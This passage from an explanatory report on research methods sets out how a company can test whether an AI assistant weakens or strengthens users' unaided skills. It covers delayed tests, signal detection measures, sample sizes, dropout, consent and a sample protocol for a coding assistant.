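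Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had similar weaknesses as an experiment. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) points out that the ban was short, that some developers may not have used ChatGPT beforehand, and that others may have bypassed it. Outages can alert a team to a serious problem, as the customer-support records could have done, but they are too haphazard to be the main test.

### Testing people alone

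With users' permission, an assistant could occasionally offer them a short problem to solve without help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a maths platform that already does something like this. One in 30 items is a randomly assigned question that checks whether students remember earlier material.

The same study shows why tests should be supervised. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on word problems in supervised tests but appeared to do better in unsupervised ones. A team with only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students had improved. Short problems also interrupt people who are trying to work, so many will decline or answer carelessly. These problems are therefore better for rough tracking than for the main result.

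The main test should come after a delay, though nobody knows the ideal length. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had worked without AI scored 53% on an immediate quiz, while those who had used it scored 41%. Two days later, the scores were 52% and 39%. The gap was similar both times, but two days is a short delay, and part of the quiz tested students' recall of their own code rather than their ability to solve new problems. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes testing people's judgment months later, on topics they haven't practised. A longer delay gives better evidence of lasting skill, but more people drop out.

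The team can also set exercises in which some of the assistant's answers are deliberately wrong. The team should tell users that an exercise contains errors, but not where, and show them the corrections as soon as they finish. Secretly planting errors in users' actual work could cause real harm.

Warning users that an exercise contains wrong answers makes them more watchful than usual, and an exercise in which half the answers are wrong is very different from using an assistant that is wrong one time in a hundred. Such an exercise measures whether people can spot a mistake when they are looking for one. To learn whether they look during normal use, the team could examine real mistakes that were discovered later, such as code that failed after a user accepted it.

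### Five measures

| Measure | What people do without AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | Solve new problems | Share right |
| Error detection | Judge a mix of right and wrong answers | Hits, false alarms and *d′* |
| Calibration | Say how likely each of their answers is to be right | Confidence compared with accuracy |
| Persistence | Try hard problems they are free to skip | Share skipped, and time spent before giving up |
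| Transfer | Solve problems less like the practice ones | Share right, by distance from practice |

To measure calibration, Trattner recommends asking for an explicit probability. A slider from "guessing" to "certain" is unsuitable because its midpoint has no clear percentage value. The team can then calculate a Brier score from the probabilities. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

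Another useful check, which Maier and colleagues used, is whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but it can miss overconfidence. Someone who is 90% confident in every right answer and 80% confident in every wrong one would get a perfect score despite being far too sure of the wrong ones.

A test of transfer needs several problems at each distance from what the user practised. For someone who has practised debugging, a near problem might be the same kind of fault in a new program, and a far one might be a faulty spreadsheet. With only one far problem, the result would depend too much on that particular spreadsheet.

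### Better judgment or more suspicion

To tell whether a design has improved users' discrimination or only made them more suspicious, researchers can use signal detection theory. Call it a hit when a user flags a wrong answer, and a false alarm when they flag a right one. Then

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. If a user flags right answers as often as wrong ones, *d′* is zero.

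Suppose a new design raises the hit rate from 0.60 to 0.75, but the false-alarm rate also rises, from 0.20 to 0.35.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *z*(hit rate) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| *z*(false-alarm rate) | −0.84 | −0.39 |
| *d′* | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Answers judged correctly if half are wrong | 70% | 70% |
| Answers judged correctly if one in ten is wrong | 78% | 66% |

These users are more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A team that tested them only on wrong answers would have reported a 15-point improvement in error detection. With an assistant that is right nine times in ten, they would catch 15 more errors per 1,000 answers but wrongly flag 135 more right answers. If their false-alarm rate had stayed at 0.20, *d′* would have risen to 1.52, showing that they had become better at telling the two apart.

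The criterion *c*, which is minus half the sum of the two *z* values, measures the overall tendency to flag. Here it falls from 0.29 to −0.14, which means that the user needs less evidence before flagging an answer.

Interfaces can shift the criterion without changing *d′*. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a particular theme. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI. But neither *d′* nor overall accuracy differed significantly between designs.

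The choice of test items can also produce a false shift. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested a game meant to help people recognise fake news. Some players saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, while others saw the sets in the reverse order. Players who got one of these orders seemed to become more inclined to call headlines fake, though the evidence was indecisive. When both orders were combined, neither this tendency nor players' ability to tell true headlines from fake ones changed significantly. A team testing an assistant should likewise swap the order of its test sets for some users.

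If a user flags every wrong answer, *z*(1) is infinite, so researchers often add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong answers, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). A user who catches all eight wrong answers then gets a hit rate of 0.94. Researchers adjust false alarms in the same way. Some papers, such as *Beyond AI advice* (2026), count accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, which leaves *d′* the same but reverses the sign of *c*.

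### How many users a test needs

The number of users per group is roughly

*n* = 15.7/*d*²,

where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. (It has nothing to do with *d′*.) The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and the 2 from having two groups.

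A team needs about 390 users in each group to detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, and about 3,200 in each group to detect a difference of 0.07, which is about the size of the gain in the two-year Khanmigo study. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, those differences are 5 points and just under 2 points.

Maier and colleagues planned to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations with a one-sided test, which required 139 people per group. Their metacognitive feedback had an effect of about five points, or roughly 0.16 standard deviations. They had about 280 people per group, but would have needed about 600 to detect that effect reliably with a two-sided test.

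Showing that a design preserves error correction can take even more people. With the same spread of scores, the team would need about 1,200 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within three points either way, even if the design truly made no difference. Testing people before practice and adjusting for their first scores would roughly halve all these numbers if first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7.

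### Signals in the logs

Removal tests are slow and expensive, so a team will want signals it can count in ordinary conversations. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in two board games. People played the end of a game with a chat assistant that had access to the best next move and would reveal it if asked, then played similar positions alone.

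Among 139 people who played Connect Four with an assistant, those who more often told it their own reasoning tended to do better when they later played alone. The same was true of the 111 people who played Othello (a correlation of 0.36). Othello players who more often asked for the solution tended to do better while they had the assistant (0.38) but worse alone (−0.22). A team that looked only at aided results would have encouraged those requests.

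Nobody was told to reason aloud, so attentive players may both talk more about the board and learn more from it. Li and colleagues adjusted for signs of skill from before the assistant appeared, but those signs barely predicted how well people played even in a group without AI, so the adjustment does little to rule out this explanation.

Voiced reasoning is also hard to count. Language models sorted the messages, and a human coder agreed with them much more closely on requests for solutions than on reasoning (0.94 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Some of the reasoning was close to a request for the answer, such as when a player named a square and asked "is that any good?" The odds of getting the best move in reply were almost seven times as high for these messages as for other voiced reasoning.

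If a company set a target for how often users state their reasoning, the measure would be easy to game. The assistant could require a sentence of reasoning before every answer, and users would soon learn to type a guess to get the answer. The measure would rise without anyone learning more. Reducing requests for help is no safer as a target. The points scheme that Maier and colleagues tested made people use the assistant less but didn't improve their unaided scores.

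Before relying on any log measure, including a classifier that counts requests for complete answers, a team should check it against removal tests. The team needs to try several designs on randomly assigned groups of users and see whether those that improve the log measure also improve unaided scores, because a correlation between the two across users isn't enough. If they do, the team can use the log measure to choose between small changes. It should repeat the check once the measure becomes a target, and keep the test questions hidden from the people who tune the assistant.

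### Dropout and secret use of AI

Even with perfect random assignment, a comparison can be misleading if different kinds of people return from each group for the final test. Suppose each of two groups has 400 people who would score 65% and 100 who would score 40%, so both average 60%. If everyone in the first group returns but the 100 weaker people in the second don't, the second group will average 65%. The design used in the second group will seem to have added five points, even though its only effect was to make the weaker people drop out.

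Even if the groups return at the same rate, dropout can bias the results, because the groups could lose different kinds of people. The team should give participants a reason to return, report who left, and estimate the result under different assumptions about how the people who left would have scored. In Trattner's health-claims study, 474 of 552 people came back after about eight days. Access to the assistant can itself be a reward. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 62% of the control group wanted to see the AI version of the task afterwards.

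People may also use another AI in secret. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with 712,930 online research tasks they had done. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the tasks, and 5% of the people accounted for 64% of those. But the data didn't cover other AI services, and the 1% is an average across a wide mix of studies. In pilots for the Python experiment described earlier, at least a quarter of the control group used AI anyway.

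If a quarter of the control group practised with AI and it affected them as it did everyone else, a true difference of 0.20 would shrink to 0.15. The team would then need about 700 people per group instead of 390.

A rule against AI does little by itself. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 decided cases in which people had used ChatGPT despite clear instructions not to, and all 60 were paid. Blocking copy and paste works better. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites research in which this halved the use of AI. A flat fee removes the financial reason to cheat. The team can also ask people afterwards whether they had help, as Maier and colleagues did, excluding 11 people. It can also supervise a random sample and compare their scores with everyone else's.

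### Privacy and consent

Before people join the study, the company should tell them that it will choose their version of the assistant at random, test them without AI and plant errors in clearly marked exercises. It doesn't have to say which version it expects to work better. It should assign versions after people agree to take part, so that the groups stay comparable. The results will then describe volunteers rather than all users.

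Liu and colleagues took their assistant away without warning, which is acceptable in a 15-minute experiment but not when someone is halfway through a real job. Trattner adds that nobody should lose help they would normally have with a high-stakes decision. A hospital could test doctors on old or simulated cases instead.

Using conversation logs requires separate permission, because they can contain trade secrets or other people's personal details. The company could count the relevant requests on its own systems, keep the counts and delete the study's copies of the conversations. An auditor needs each person's group and scores, but not their name. If the participants are employees, their managers should see only group averages. Otherwise someone could miss a promotion because of a poor score, and people would have a strong reason to cheat or refuse to take part.

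### A four-week protocol for a coding assistant

Suppose a company wants to know whether a coaching version of its coding assistant makes developers better at finding and repairing faults on their own. It recruits 1,500 developers and assigns 500 to each of three groups:

- **Ordinary assistant:** it finds and fixes a fault on request.
- **Coaching assistant:** it asks where the developer thinks the fault is and why, gives a hint, and supplies the fix only after an attempt.
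- **No AI:** developers have the documentation and a web search without AI answers.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Developers give consent and take a first test alone. The company then assigns them at random. |
| 1–14 | Everyone does four 45-minute practice sessions on the same faulty programs and sees the correct repair after each one. |
| 15–27 | No practice. |
| 28 | Everyone takes a second test alone, then does three more problems with the ordinary assistant. |

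The groups differ only in the practice sessions. Developers keep their usual AI tools for their own work throughout, since many would refuse to take part otherwise.

Each test has 16 short, AI-written changes to unfamiliar programs. Eight work and eight contain a planted fault, and developers know that some are faulty but not how many. For each change, they say whether it works and how sure they are, and repair it if they think it doesn't. The main score is the share of changes they handle correctly, which means leaving a working one alone or repairing a faulty one. Half the changes are to programs that resemble the practice ones, and half use a different programming language. Developers can skip any change, which gives a measure of persistence. Half the developers take test A first, and the rest take test B first.

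Everyone in the test works on the same programs, because developers' results on their own projects could reflect the assistant's good work rather than their own skill. Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a small web game, either with an agent that wrote the code or with a limited chatbot. Students who used the agent understood their code much less well, yet they did slightly better when they later had to extend it without the agent, apparently because they started from better code.

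The company pays developers a flat fee, most of it for the final session. It blocks pasting and watches a random fifth of the developers by screen share. Before starting, it publishes its main comparison, between the coaching group and the no-AI group, and a margin of three points. If 80% of developers return, each group will have 400. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7 between the two tests, the 95% confidence interval will extend about 2.5 points either side of the measured difference.

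| Coaching group minus no-AI group | Plausible range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +6 points | +3.5 to +8.5 | Strengthens error correction |
| +4 | +1.5 to +6.5 | Better than practice without AI, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 0 | −2.5 to +2.5 | Preserves it |
| −2 | −4.5 to +0.5 | Inconclusive |
| −6 | −8.5 to −3.5 | Replaces it |

A true gain of five points would most likely produce a result like the second row, so a company that needs a firmer answer should recruit more people. It should also check *d′* and the criterion. If the coaching group repairs more faults but also changes more correct code, the coaching may mostly have made developers more suspicious.

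The three extra problems on day 28 show whether developers who had coaching ask the ordinary assistant for hints or go back to asking for fixes. If the coaching version does well, the company could randomly assign developers to one of the two assistants for everyday work and give them the same kind of test four weeks later. That second study would have no control group, but it would show whether coaching still helps developers who have a deadline.
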